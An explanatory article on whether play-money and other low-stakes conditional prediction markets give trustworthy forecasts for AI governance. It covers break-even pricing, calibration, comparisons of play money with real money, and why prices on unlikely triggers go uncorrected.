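# How reliable are low-stakes conditional markets for forecasting AI governance?

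## What a low-stakes conditional market is and what its price means

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum if a future event happens and nothing if it does not. If a share that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively give the event roughly a 30% chance. In a conditional market, traders bet on whether one event (the outcome) will happen, and their bets count only if another event (the trigger) happens first. If the trigger never happens, everyone gets a refund.

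Conditional markets appeal to people who plan for AI because so much of their planning depends on events that may never occur. Governments, international bodies and AI companies decide how AI may be built or used, through laws, treaties, licence rules and pauses, and a disaster might well change what they are willing to do. A conditional price seems to give the probability that they would take a particular step if the disaster happened. But many of these prices come from low-stakes markets, in which traders risk play money, points or reputation and at most compete for a small prize. To judge whether to trust such a price, a planner first needs to know what it would mean if the market worked as intended.

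### A single bet

An example of a conditional question is "If an AI system causes a serious incident by the end of 2027, will the United States adopt an AI safety law by the end of 2028?" Both halves already exist as separate questions on Manifold, a website where anyone can open a market and bet a play currency called mana (M). The trigger question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, requires $1 billion of damage caused directly by an AI system and counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. The outcome question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, requires a federal law or executive order that puts at least one new safety requirement, such as a risk assessment or incident reporting, on a private developer or deployer of AI. In May 2026, traders gave that a 26% chance of happening within the year, whether or not an incident occurred.

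Suppose the conditional market stands at 40% and a trader spends M40 on 100 YES shares, each of which pays M1 if the law passes. If 2027 ends without a serious incident, Manifold returns her M40, though she couldn't use it in the meantime. If the incident happens and the law passes before the deadline, she collects M100, a gain of M60. If the incident happens and the law doesn't pass by then, she loses her M40.

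Manifold calls the refund an "N/A" resolution, and it reverses every trade in the market. Traders who sold early at a profit have to give the profit back, which can push their account below zero. Traders therefore can't avoid the condition by selling before anyone knows whether the trigger will happen.

### The break-even price

Write q for the probability of the trigger, p for the probability of the outcome given the trigger, and m for the price of a YES share that pays 1. The refund contributes nothing to the trader's profit. The other two endings contribute a gain of 1 − m with probability q × p, and a loss of m with probability q × (1 − p). Her expected profit per share is therefore

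q × p × (1 − m) − q × (1 − p) × m = q × (p − m).

This is zero when m = p, for any q above zero. Someone who thinks the outcome is more likely, given the trigger, than the price implies expects to gain by buying YES, and someone who thinks it is less likely expects to gain by buying NO. Trading offers an expected profit until the price equals P(outcome | trigger).

Suppose the trader can buy at 0.40, gives the incident a 20% chance, and thinks a law would follow 55% of such incidents. If she bought one share in each of 1,000 imagined runs of history, she would expect 800 refunds. She would gain M0.60 in each of 110 runs, or M66 in total, and lose M0.40 in each of the other 90, or M36 in total. Her net gain would be M30, or M0.03 a share. At a price of 0.55, her gains and losses would both be M49.50, so she would have no reason to trade. If she thought the incident 80% likely, the break-even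 price would still be 0.55, but her expected profit at 0.40 would be four times as large.

*Prediction Market Mysteries*, a short explanation of these contracts, reaches the same result without algebra. Its example is a 2008 market on a Democratic victory in which trades are called off unless Hillary Clinton is the nominee. Traders should average only over the scenarios in which she is, so a price of 60 cents means that the Democrats win in about 60% of those. (One can get the same number by dividing the price of a joint contract, which pays only if trigger and outcome both happen, by the price of a bet on the trigger alone.)

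The derivation ignores fees, which can wipe out a small expected profit, and assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and to having their money tied up. *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes an early experiment that suggests how much the last assumption matters. The blogger listed six books he might review and opened a Manifold market on each, asking whether the review, if he wrote it, would get more than 125 likes. Only 44% of his earlier reviews had, yet all six prices were above 44%. He guessed that readers were buying YES to vote for the reviews they wanted, and that nobody corrected the prices because doing so meant tying up scarce mana for a year for a small return, in a market that might end in a refund.

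If he guessed right, those readers were also breaking another assumption, that the trigger does not depend on the price, because they were betting in order to make a review happen. When the price affects whether the trigger occurs, traders have reasons to move the price that are unrelated to the outcome, and someone with a losing position may even be able to cause her own refund. This is a minor worry for an AI disaster, which no one will cause or prevent because of a price on Manifold. It is a bigger worry when the trigger is a choice, such as an AI company's decision to pause.

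In the algebra, a refund means that the trigger did not happen, but Manifold's guide for its moderators also lets them cancel a market when they cannot agree how to read its terms. Triggers about AI are prone to such disagreements. In Manifold's *If an AI system is responsible for the deaths of >= 5000*, traders bet on which company would be most to blame if AI killed at least 5,000 Americans before 2028. One trader asked whether a rise in suicides correlated with heavy AI use would count. The market's creator said that a consensus of several studies could be enough, and kept the final judgment for himself. If unclear cases end in refunds, the price is the chance of the outcome given a trigger that everyone recognises.

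### What traders stand to lose

Manifold's traders risk the least. They bet with mana, a play currency that Manifold does not exchange for cash. Each new user gets M1,000 and can earn more through daily activity and referrals, or buy it. Manifold also tried a sweepstakes version as a legal way around American limits on real-money markets. In March 2025, it told its investors that it had returned to play money because too few people used the sweepstakes version and the limits had loosened.

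Prices on Manifold come partly from traders' standing offers and partly from an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts the price by a formula after each trade. A market therefore shows a probability even when hardly anyone has bet. The person who opens a market writes the question, picks the opening probability, decides the result, and may also trade (Chen, Zhu and Zheng 2026, *Crowds Believe in You*). At least nine in ten markets in that paper's sample opened at the default of 50%, so a price of 50% with two or three traders may not be a forecast at all.

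Refunds on Manifold are also less certain than they used to be. In May 2024 a commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that creators were about to lose the power to resolve their own markets N/A. The change was meant to stop traders from cashing out profits that a cancellation would later claw back, but he had already promised his traders refunds and did not know how he would provide them. Manifold now reserves N/A for moderators and staff and advises users not to create markets that rely on it. Even so, the market on 5,000 deaths, active in January 2026, is still set to resolve N/A if no such disaster happens. Another user told its creator that he would prefer an answer for "there is no event", but the creator kept the refund because he cared about relative risk, which is what conditional markets are meant to measure.

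Hypermind, which has run since 2014, also uses play money but makes it scarce. Everyone starts with the same amount and gets no refills, so bad forecasters run out and good ones gain influence over prices, according to the company's own report, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026). The best traders share a few thousand euros a year in prizes. These totaled €72,000 over twelve years and 1,141 markets, or about €63 a market.

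Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site publishes a time-weighted median of their forecasts, called the Community Prediction. Users earn points, plus some cash in tournaments. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the points are based on a logarithmic rule that gives forecasters the highest average score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and enters 80% gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not, an average gain of 28 by her own estimate. If she enters 90% instead, she gains 85 or loses 232, and the average gain falls to about 22.

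Metaculus (2023) introduced its version of a conditional market, the conditional pair, which links a "parent" question (the trigger) to a "child" question (the outcome). Forecasters give two probabilities for the child, one if the parent resolves yes and one if it resolves no, and Metaculus scores only the branch that comes true. Leaving the other branch unscored works like a refund, in that it scales down the expected reward for a forecast but forecasters still do best by answering honestly. Since a forecast ties up no money, users have less reason to skip pairs with an unlikely parent, though they may not think very hard about them.

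In an early pair of conditional forecasts, the chance of Alphabet's value falling below $1 trillion was 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it did not. Seeing both forecasts together is useful, but the gap between them is not the effect of Bing's success, since something else could drive both Bing's share and Alphabet's value. One of the first pairs Metaculus listed was about AI governance, specifically whether the US would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if machines reached parity with human intelligence by 2040. Metaculus designed its *Conditional Cup*, a tournament scheduled to run from October 2023 to December 2024, around some 60 such questions.

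Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges, included here mainly for comparison. On Polymarket, a winning share pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing, so someone who buys at 40 cents can lose that money. Both exchanges charge fees on many trades. According to whirligigbear's *Maker/Taker Math on Kalshi*, Kalshi's basic fee for a trader who accepts an existing offer is 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars a contract at price P, which peaks at 1.75 cents. Polymarket uses the same formula with different rates, which as of May 2026 were 0.04 for politics and technology and zero for geopolitics. Both exchanges have also paid traders for holding positions until a market resolves. In December 2026, Kalshi was offering 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US customers with an average balance of at least $250, and Polymarket has paid a 4% reward on holdings in some markets.

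### Calibration, accuracy and telling events apart

Even if a price accurately reflects what traders believe, those beliefs may be false. The usual check is calibration, which measures how closely forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events given a probability near 30%, for example, about 30% should happen, and likewise at every other level. Servan-Schreiber grouped Hypermind's trades into price bands five points wide and found that prices and frequencies differed by about one point on average.

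The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast's probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some publishers add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles the score. The 0.249 that Servan-Schreiber reports for Hypermind's two-outcome markets is doubled in this way, so it is about 0.12 on the ordinary scale and is not comparable with the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

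Good calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose three forecasters each answer the same 100 questions about whether some AI bill will pass, and 30 of the questions resolve yes.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Bills that passed | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% on all 100 | 30 of 100 | Perfect | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on 20, 15% on 80 | 18 of 20, 12 of 80 | Perfect | 0.12 |
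| Cleo | 60% on 30, 40% on 70 | 30 of 30, 0 of 70 | Poor | 0.16 |

Ana knows only the base rate, meaning how often events of this kind have happened in the past. She is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot tell a planner which bill to prepare for. Ben is equally well calibrated and far more useful. Cleo sorts the bills perfectly, but her probabilities are not extreme enough.

The Brier score measures both qualities. Someone who always states the base rate would score 0.21 here. A forecaster's score equals that number plus a penalty for bad calibration, minus a credit for separating the events that happen from those that do not. Ana has no penalty and no credit. Ben has a credit of 0.09. Cleo has the maximum credit, 0.21, and a penalty of 0.16.

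Cleo's forecasts are easy to correct, because anyone with her record can read her 60% as near certainty. Ana's can't be corrected that way, because they don't separate events that happen from events that don't. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in 6,150 Manifold markets where people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The final prices were too high by 4.4 percentage points on average, but the larger problem was that they did a poor job of separating the people who succeeded from those who failed. A correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%.

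Hypermind's prices did contain this kind of information. In its yes/no markets, 62% of which ended in "no", always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.24, while Hypermind scored 0.11. This slightly overstates Hypermind's accuracy, because Servan-Schreiber averages over every day a market was open, including the last days, when the outcome may have been nearly certain.

When addressing whether play money works, Manifold points first to its site-wide calibration record. That record can reassure a planner looking at a 40% price on an AI law about 40% prices in general, but it cannot show whether traders know anything about this law beyond the base rate. The record may also cover few markets like this one. A cancelled market has no yes-or-no result to compare with its price, which is why Chen and colleagues left such markets out of their sample, and a conditional market can be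 graded only if its trigger happens.

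## Whether real money makes forecasts more accurate

The conditional questions about AI described so far come from Manifold and Metaculus, where forecasters have no money at stake. Research since 2003, mostly on sports and elections, has found that the gap in accuracy between real-money and play-money forecasts is small and hard to measure, although many economists would expect forecasts to be worse without real money.

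### Why money might help, and why it might not

According to *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004), a market has to give traders a reason to bet on what they really believe, give them a reason to look for information, and combine their opinions into one number.

The clearest advantage of real money is that it pays traders to do research. Suppose a trader spends a week reading committee drafts and concludes that a law priced at 40% has a 50% chance. If she can buy 10,000 shares at that price on a real-money exchange, she expects to make $1,000 before fees. On Manifold, the same work would earn her only mana, the site's play money. Real money also lets her bet more when she is more confident, and it attracts people who care more about profit than about the result.

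According to the marginal-trader hypothesis, a few active and unbiased traders with enough money can set the price even if most participants are biased. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analyzed anonymized data provided by Kalshi on trades from the month before the 2024 US election. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns of any group. Traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume, mostly backed Donald Trump, and had the highest returns. Among those with more than 100 trades, the direction of the bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

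PredictIt, a real-money exchange that caps each trader at $850 per contract, leaves less room for such corrections. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%. (The contrast with Kalshi is rough, because the PredictIt records include each trader's party and the Kalshi records only a zip code.)

The argument for play money is that it gives more weight to traders who have forecast well. On a real-money exchange, the size of a bet depends partly on the trader's wealth, which may come from a salary or an inheritance and have little to do with forecasting skill. In a play-money market, traders build up wealth mainly by making correct forecasts. By 2003, some traders on the play-money site NewsFutures had built up as much as 20,000 times their starting allowance. The argument applies well to Hypermind, where nobody gets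 a refill, but less well to Manifold, where anyone can buy mana.

### Two early studies

In 2003, a Pentagon plan for a market on geopolitical events collapsed after an outcry in Congress, and some of its defenders insisted that such forecasts needed real money. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026), who ran the play-money exchange NewsFutures, recalls betting one of them, the economist Justin Wolfers, a bottle of wine that its prices would be as good as those of a real-money exchange. The two then ran the first direct test of the question with two other researchers. Servan-Schreiber had a business to promote, but the concern about bias is smaller because Wolfers, his co-author, had bet on the opposite result.

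They compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money exchange based in Ireland, on 208 American football games between September and December 2003. For each game they used the last trade price before noon on game day, usually several hours before the start. Both sites sold the same kind of contract and had roughly 10,000 active members. An average game attracted about 100 traders on NewsFutures and $7,530 in trades on TradeSports. NewsFutures traders had nothing of value to lose, though those with the most play money could bid it on a few monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

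The two markets were about equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.219 for TradeSports and 0.218 for NewsFutures. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th after 14 weeks, and they finished the season 6th and 8th.

The tie between play money and real money in football is not very informative, though, because every sensible forecasting method scored within a narrow range. The two sites' prices differed by only 3.4 points on average, so neither could have beaten the other by much. Even the plain average of the contestants' forecasts scored 0.227, against 0.25 for giving each team a 50% chance in every game. *Prediction Without Markets*, which compares markets with polls and statistical models on several thousand sports and film events, makes a related criticism of earlier research for mostly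 ranking forecasting methods. It instead examines whether the differences are large enough to matter in practice.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own study. Newspapers and television cover football intensely, and large betting markets already exist, so traders on either site could get most of the relevant information for free. The markets therefore mainly served to weigh opinions against each other, a task for which play money should work well.

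Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) concluded that real-money and play-money markets were both reasonably accurate, but that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on events outside sports. They used a sequential test, which means they checked the evidence as results accumulated and stopped once it clearly favored one side.

The two findings are compatible if real money improves accuracy mainly by rewarding research. A trader who wants to forecast a football game can read the sports pages, but one who wants to forecast a vote in a legislature may have to look harder for information, and play money gives her less reason to bother. Another possible explanation is the number of traders. Around 100 people traded each football game on NewsFutures, while a play-money market on an obscure political event may attract only a handful. On either explanation, low stakes should reduce accuracy more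 in a market on an AI law than in a market on football.

### Hypermind against Polymarket and Kalshi

The largest recent body of evidence for play money is a report on nearly a million Hypermind trades by Servan-Schreiber, who also launched the platform. Elections and geopolitics made up 70% of the markets and economics another 21%. These topics are much closer to AI governance than football is, although only 4% of the markets were about science, technology or health.

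For the comparison with real money, Servan-Schreiber used each market's price halfway through its life. The Brier scores for Polymarket and Kalshi come from Brier.fyi, an independent site that had selected markets with close counterparts on other platforms. Both exchanges did worst on sports, which Hypermind seldom covers, so he also reweighted their average scores to match Hypermind's mix of topics.

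| | Hypermind | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets in the Brier comparison | 1,141 | 259 | 183 |
| Brier score, own mix of topics | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| Brier score, Hypermind's mix of topics | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Prices in the calibration comparison | 3,371 | 9,222 | 347,373 |
| Average calibration error (points) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

At face value, play-money forecasts were more accurate than real-money forecasts and equally well calibrated. Servan-Schreiber claims only that the three platforms are in the same range, and he is right not to claim more.

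The biggest problem is that the platforms had different questions. Some elections are much easier to predict than others, so giving "elections and geopolitics" the same weight on each platform doesn't make their election questions equally hard. Economics also counts for 21% of the adjusted scores but made up only 7% of the exchanges' samples, about 18 markets on Polymarket and 13 on Kalshi. A couple of surprises in those 13 would have changed Kalshi's adjusted score noticeably.

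The scoring may also make Hypermind look more accurate than it is. Many of its markets have three or more possible outcomes, and this comparison counts each outcome as a separate yes/no forecast. Many of those outcomes are long shots, which are easy to score well on. In a race with ten candidates, someone who knows nothing and gives each of them 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09, far better than the 0.25 she would get for saying 50% on a yes/no question. This probably isn't the full explanation, because Hypermind's two-outcome markets alone scored about 0.12, averaged over every day they were open. But such differences in format could easily produce a gap of three or four hundredths.

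The calibration figures are easier to compare, since a platform can be well calibrated on hard questions as well as easy ones. But these samples are lopsided too. In Kalshi's sample, 88% of the prices were between 45% and 50%, because the exchange lists huge numbers of short-term contracts that are close to coin tosses. Those contracts are very little help in judging how it prices laws or treaties. Servan-Schreiber points out that Hypermind's error is small enough to be due to chance, while the two exchanges' errors are not. This is partly because Hypermind's sample is about a hundredth the size of Kalshi's, and real errors are harder to detect in small samples.

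Finally, Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind and argues publicly that prediction markets don't need money. He has published the trading data, so others can check his calculations. He also says that Hypermind beat PredictIt by 16% and the British betting exchange Betfair by 17% on four political events of 2016 and 2017, including Brexit and Trump's first victory. That comparison does use the same events for each platform, but it covers only four, which he picked because they were famous surprises.

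### The same questions on different platforms

Comparing platforms on identical questions avoids most of these problems. Elections provide the most material for such comparisons because every platform covers them, but a comparison based on one result can easily mislead.

Before the 2022 US midterm elections, prices for the same races differed considerably between platforms. *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, by the blogger First Sigma, scored the forecasts from the day before the vote. Metaculus came first, followed in order by FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model, Manifold, Polymarket and PredictIt. The low-stakes platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, both beat the real-money exchanges, Polymarket and PredictIt. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten writes in *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* that this result was one of his reasons for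 trusting forecasters with no money at stake over real-money markets in 2024.

First Sigma drew a much weaker conclusion because races tend to move together, so the 2022 races amounted to almost a single test of whether the polls were biased. The markets expected the polls to understate Republican support again, but the polls didn't. First Sigma roughly estimated that it would take 10 to 50 similar results to establish a difference between the platforms.

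Manifold's good results also owed a lot to First Sigma, one of its largest traders, who believed the polls and held by far the biggest position on a Democratic Senate. Its traders did well partly by choosing whom to copy. Most of the other mana in those markets was bet towards either FiveThirtyEight's forecast or the real-money price, so Manifold ended up between the two on most races.

The Salem Center, a research center, ran a forecasting tournament on Manifold's software, with a separate play currency and a similar but different group of users. Those users gave the Republicans a 74% chance of winning the Senate, when traders on Manifold's main site gave them 58%. The Democrats won the Senate, and the tournament got the worst score of any platform in First Sigma's comparison. Both groups were betting play money under the same rules, so the difference must have come from who was trading.

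In 2024 the ranking turned around. Crane and Strumpf scored daily forecasts of the presidential race over the final month:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 |
| Three poll-based models | 0.241 to 0.252 |

The exchanges without tight caps did best, the capped exchange came next, and the models came last, as one would expect if money improves forecasts. But nearly all of the gap between the exchanges comes from a difference of a few percentage points on one event. Over that month, Trump's chances averaged about 57% on Kalshi and 53% on PredictIt. If Harris had won, those prices would have scored roughly 0.33 and 0.28, and PredictIt, the capped exchange, would have looked better. The seven battleground states provide only limited further evidence, because Trump won them all. PredictIt also covered the Senate races in Arizona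 and Ohio, which went to different parties, and there it scored almost the same as Kalshi (0.119 against 0.117).

*Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis of the same election by Clinton and Huang that found the opposite order. Across more than 2,500 markets, prices favored the correct outcome in 67% of Polymarket's markets and 78% of Kalshi's, while PredictIt, which had the tightest betting limits and far less trading, did better than either. DL News reports that the analysis covered every political market on the three exchanges during the last five weeks of the campaign, and that a Kalshi spokesman dismissed the method as a misunderstanding of prediction markets. Kalshi has an interest in saying so, but each exchange was judged on its own list of questions. On the questions PredictIt shared with Kalshi, Crane and Strumpf found PredictIt slightly less accurate, so its large lead in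 Clinton and Huang's analysis may have more to do with which questions the exchanges listed than with how much people could bet.

Outside elections, the broadest comparison is Brier.fyi itself. Its developer, wasabipesto, in *Calibration City*, reported in 2025 that the site had linked 931 markets across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Kalshi had the best overall score, by only a few percent. It was good at sports, as was Polymarket, while Metaculus did best on scientific topics. Manifold ranked low enough to annoy Austin Chen, one of its founders, who wrote that he hoped the result would push the company to find out why. (Kalshi has the worst unadjusted score in Hypermind's comparison, which draws on the same site a year later. An average can change a lot when the questions do.)

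Low-stakes platforms also differ from each other in accuracy. A bot copied a set of Metaculus questions to Manifold, and on the 64 that had resolved, Metaculus had the better Brier score, 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107. Metaculus was ahead on 48 of them. The comparison was done by a Metaculus employee, using questions that Metaculus users had chosen to forecast, and most of the questions had far more forecasters on Metaculus. Still, the gap of about 0.02 between these two sites, where nobody risks cash, is as large as many of the gaps between real-money and play-money platforms.

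An undergraduate thesis may eventually provide a cleaner comparison of Manifold and Polymarket. According to a Manifold market opened in 2025, *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?*, the student planned to compare at least 150 pairs of markets with identical terms, on topics from sports to economics, using prices one week before resolution. The student would leave out markets likely to move together, including many on politics, to avoid counting the same surprise many times. The test estimates how often a gap as large as the observed one would appear if chance alone determined which forecast in each pair was better. In September 2025 the market was still open, and traders gave a 55% chance that Polymarket would prove significantly more accurate. A "no" would not establish that the two are equally accurate, because 150 pairs could easily miss a modest difference.

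The early data suggest that play-money prices go wrong when traders forget about a market. In most of the roughly 100 pairs the student plotted, the Manifold and Polymarket prices were close, but a few Manifold prices didn't change for weeks while Polymarket's moved. One was for a market on how many SpaceX Starship launches would reach space in 2024, which people had forgotten about. A forgotten price has little effect on a site's average accuracy, but it is a serious problem for anyone relying on that price.

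It's odd that there isn't more evidence of this kind, given how long people have argued about the question. One reason is that matching questions across platforms is slow. *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy*, a project on the funding site Manifund, had found 43 questions with matching terms on Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold when its organizers last reported, and they were still fixing errors in the data. Another reason is that many of the people who do this work have a commercial interest in the results. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by Karvetski, a data scientist at Good Judgment, finds that the company's professional "Superforecasters" did better than Polymarket on central bank decisions.

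### Whether more trading helps

If money motivates traders to research a question, markets with more money in them should be more accurate. Dan Schwarz, in *Asterisk* (2026), tested this on Kalshi and Polymarket. Schwarz used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts. He started with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to March 2026 and excluded categories such as sports, cryptocurrency prices and celebrity gossip. That left 13,500, about half of which he judged potentially useful to someone making a decision. He then checked prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled.

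Schwarz found that higher volume went with higher accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, roughly a quarter of the sample, but he found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. He suggests that the busiest short markets may be on entertaining subjects that attract ill-informed traders, and that experts take time to arrive. He also suspects that some high-volume markets consist of a few people betting thousands of dollars each.

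Long-running markets matter more for AI governance because laws and treaties take months or years. For those markets, the finding is a reason to trust thinly traded prices less. It doesn't establish that the money caused the accuracy, because a market with clear terms and plenty of news coverage may both attract more bets and be easier to forecast.

The 2024 election offers a small example of how markets perform when traders bet little money. Six days before the vote, Kalshi opened markets on 24 races for the House of Representatives, and traders bet $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 per race. The markets' Brier score was 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every candidate a 50% chance, while FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 on the same races. In the Senate races, where traders had bet $10.1 million, Kalshi scored 0.090 and the model 0.094. Crane and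 Strumpf admit that six days are too few to tell whether the House markets did poorly because little money was bet or because they happened to have a bad week.

Large bets don't always improve a price. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that political prices tend to sit too close to 50%. On Kalshi, this bias was worse where trades were large. The estimate for Polymarket was less precise.

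A small amount of trading may make Manifold's forecasts much more accurate. The blog post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that accuracy improved as total volume rose from M100 to M10,000 and then stopped improving. Most of the gain came in the first M1,000, which is no more than one new user's starting balance. However, a reader pointed out that the author had selected markets using information unavailable at the time of the forecast, such as the final number of traders. The author agreed and said he would withdraw the post, so these thresholds are weak evidence at best.

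### What carries over to conditional markets

These studies all cover ordinary markets, which end in a yes or a no. They give a planner little reason to dismiss a conditional price merely because people bet mana on it, and more reason to check whether anyone has traded the market lately and whether those traders are likely to know anything about the subject.

Conditional markets may lack some of the outside forecasts that help play-money traders in ordinary markets. In 2022 Manifold's traders could copy FiveThirtyEight or Polymarket. Traders estimating whether an AI law would pass after a hypothetical disaster will rarely find a poll or a real-money price to copy. Schwarz counted only a few dozen AI markets on the two big exchanges, with $25 million staked on questions about which company would have the best model by a given date. Play money probably works least well when traders have to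 do their own research, as they would here.

Play money's main advantage may also shrink, because it depends on good forecasters gaining mana and bad ones losing it, and a refund returns both to where they started. If most conditional markets on AI end in refunds, the traders with the most mana will have earned it in other markets, perhaps by predicting elections or Elon Musk's actions.

Real money would not necessarily solve this. The trader who spent a week reading committee drafts expected to make $1,000 on her 10,000 shares. If the same bet counted only after an AI disaster that she thought 5% likely, she would expect to make $50 and have $4,000 tied up while she waited.

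## Why prices go uncorrected when the trigger is unlikely

When the trigger is unlikely, a trader expects less profit from correcting a wrong price, but she still has to do the research, pay any fees and leave her money in the market. If the trigger is unlikely enough, she would lose money on average by correcting the price, so it can stay wrong even if every trader knows it is wrong.

### What a correction earns

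Suppose a trader stakes M1 on YES at price m, and believes the outcome has probability p if the trigger happens. Her M1 buys 1/m shares, so if the trigger happens she expects a profit of g = (p − m)/m. If the bet ends in a refund, she loses c, the part of her stake that went on fees and does not come back. Either way she gives up w, the return her mana could have earned elsewhere. If the trigger has probability q, her expected return on each M1 is

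q × g − (1 − q) × c − w.

If a trader thinks a price of 38% should be 44%, g is 0.06/0.38, or about 16%. If a refund costs her M3 on a stake of M140, c is about 2%. With w set to zero for now, she breaks even when q, the probability of the trigger, is c/(g + c), or about 12%. If the trigger is only 5% likely, she should expect to lose about 1.2% of her stake even if her estimate of 44% is correct.

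Even 12% is too low a threshold for most of her bet, because it applies only to the first share she buys. Her own buying pushes the price up, and by the time it reaches 44% she has paid about 41% on average. On M140 she then expects to gain about M10 if the trigger happens, against the M3 she loses if it does not, so the trigger has to be about 23% likely. (Both thresholds are higher if she also pays the fee when the trigger happens.)

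### Kamala Harris's running mates

These figures come from a real trade on a Manifold market in the summer of 2024, when Kamala Harris was choosing a running mate. The market showed her chance of winning the presidency with each possible candidate. It worked as a set of separate conditional markets, and trades on every candidate except the one she chose would be refunded. The columnist Matthew Yglesias used it to argue that Harris should do more to court Republicans who disliked Trump, though he added that he took the numbers "seriously but not literally".

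In *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage*, a trader describes correcting the price for Harris's chance of winning if she chose Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, as her running mate. Someone had pushed it down to 38%, and hardly anyone else had bet on it. The trader spent M140, which cost 14 to 20 cents to buy, to bring it back to 44%. That was Harris's overall chance of winning, and it matched her Polymarket price on August 5, according to *Kamalamentum vs. economic headwinds* (Silver, 2024). The trader assumed that Harris would not choose Whitmer and expected to get back all but about M3, less than half a cent. The trader was partly annoyed by the market's popularity and partly wanted to make the prices more sensible.

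Manifold's politics newsletter then gave Whitmer four paragraphs and cited the number as evidence that she was a reasonable choice. The trader still had M140 in the market when the newsletter came out, and selling would have sent the number back below 40%. The number was not evidence of how voters would respond to Whitmer, because the trader had copied it from Harris's overall odds.

Traders had much better reasons to get the price right for some of the other candidates. On August 5, the day before Harris announced her choice, Polymarket traders gave Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro a 68% chance of joining the ticket, according to CoinDesk's *Harris Likely to Pick Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro for Veep, Prediction Markets Say* (2024). At those odds, the first person to correct a price of 38% that should have been 44% would have expected a return of about 10%. For a candidate with a 1% chance,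 whose price readers saw in the same list, the same correction would have had an expected loss of about 2%.

The newsletter's author apologized in the comments and called the citation sloppy. The author had already believed that Harris and Whitmer would have about those odds, and cited the market because its prices matched that view. The author still thought conditional markets could be useful, especially when the trigger was more than 25% likely. That threshold is close to the 23% that the M140 trade needed to break even.

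The market's creator was less worried, arguing that a popularity contest works better when voting costs money. That is true, but voting for a long shot cost very little. Anyone who wanted to promote Whitmer could have bought the same publicity for half a cent.

Forecasters on Metaculus had no money to tie up. In its version of the question, *2024 Democratic Vice Presidential Nominee?*, 26 forecasters gave Harris a 55% chance with Shapiro as her running mate and a 55% chance without him. They may have carefully judged that Shapiro made no difference, or they may have entered the same overall forecast twice.

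### Triggers near 50%

The trader concluded that people should almost never take conditional markets seriously. A reader replied that this went too far, because many triggers are much more likely than a Whitmer nomination. In a market on how many people will cross the border if the Republicans win the presidency, for example, the chance of a refund is only about half.

Traders have less reason to correct a price when the trigger is unlikely. If the trigger doesn't happen, their trades are refunded, at a loss assumed here to be 2%. With a 50% chance of the trigger, the first share bought at 38% has an expected return of about 7% if the right price is 44%. That is less than half of the 16% it would have in an ordinary market, but still a good reason to trade. An error in a 38% price has to be at least about 0.8 points to be worth correcting when the trigger is 50% likely, about 7 points when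 it is 10% likely, and about 40 points when it is 2% likely.

### Dividing one price by another

A market can produce a conditional forecast without refunding trades. Readers of the Harris post recommended dividing the price of a joint contract by the price of a contract on the trigger, and pointed out that a suitable market already existed. A running mate becomes vice president only if the ticket wins, so a market on the next vice president is close to a set of joint contracts.

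The method works well for likely triggers. If the prices implied a 68% chance that Shapiro would join the ticket and a 30% chance that he would become vice president, Harris's implied chance of winning with him was 30/68, or 44%. If each price were wrong by one percentage point, the answer would still be between 42% and 46%.

Dividing the joint contract's price by the trigger's price to estimate a conditional probability can fail completely when the trigger is unlikely. Suppose the joint contract trades at 1% and the trigger at 4%, which implies a conditional probability of 25%. If each price could be wrong by one percentage point, the joint probability is between 0% and 2% and the trigger's is between 3% and 5%, so the conditional probability could be anywhere from 0% to 67%. Even if the only error comes from rounding each price to the nearest whole percent, the range is 11% to 43%.

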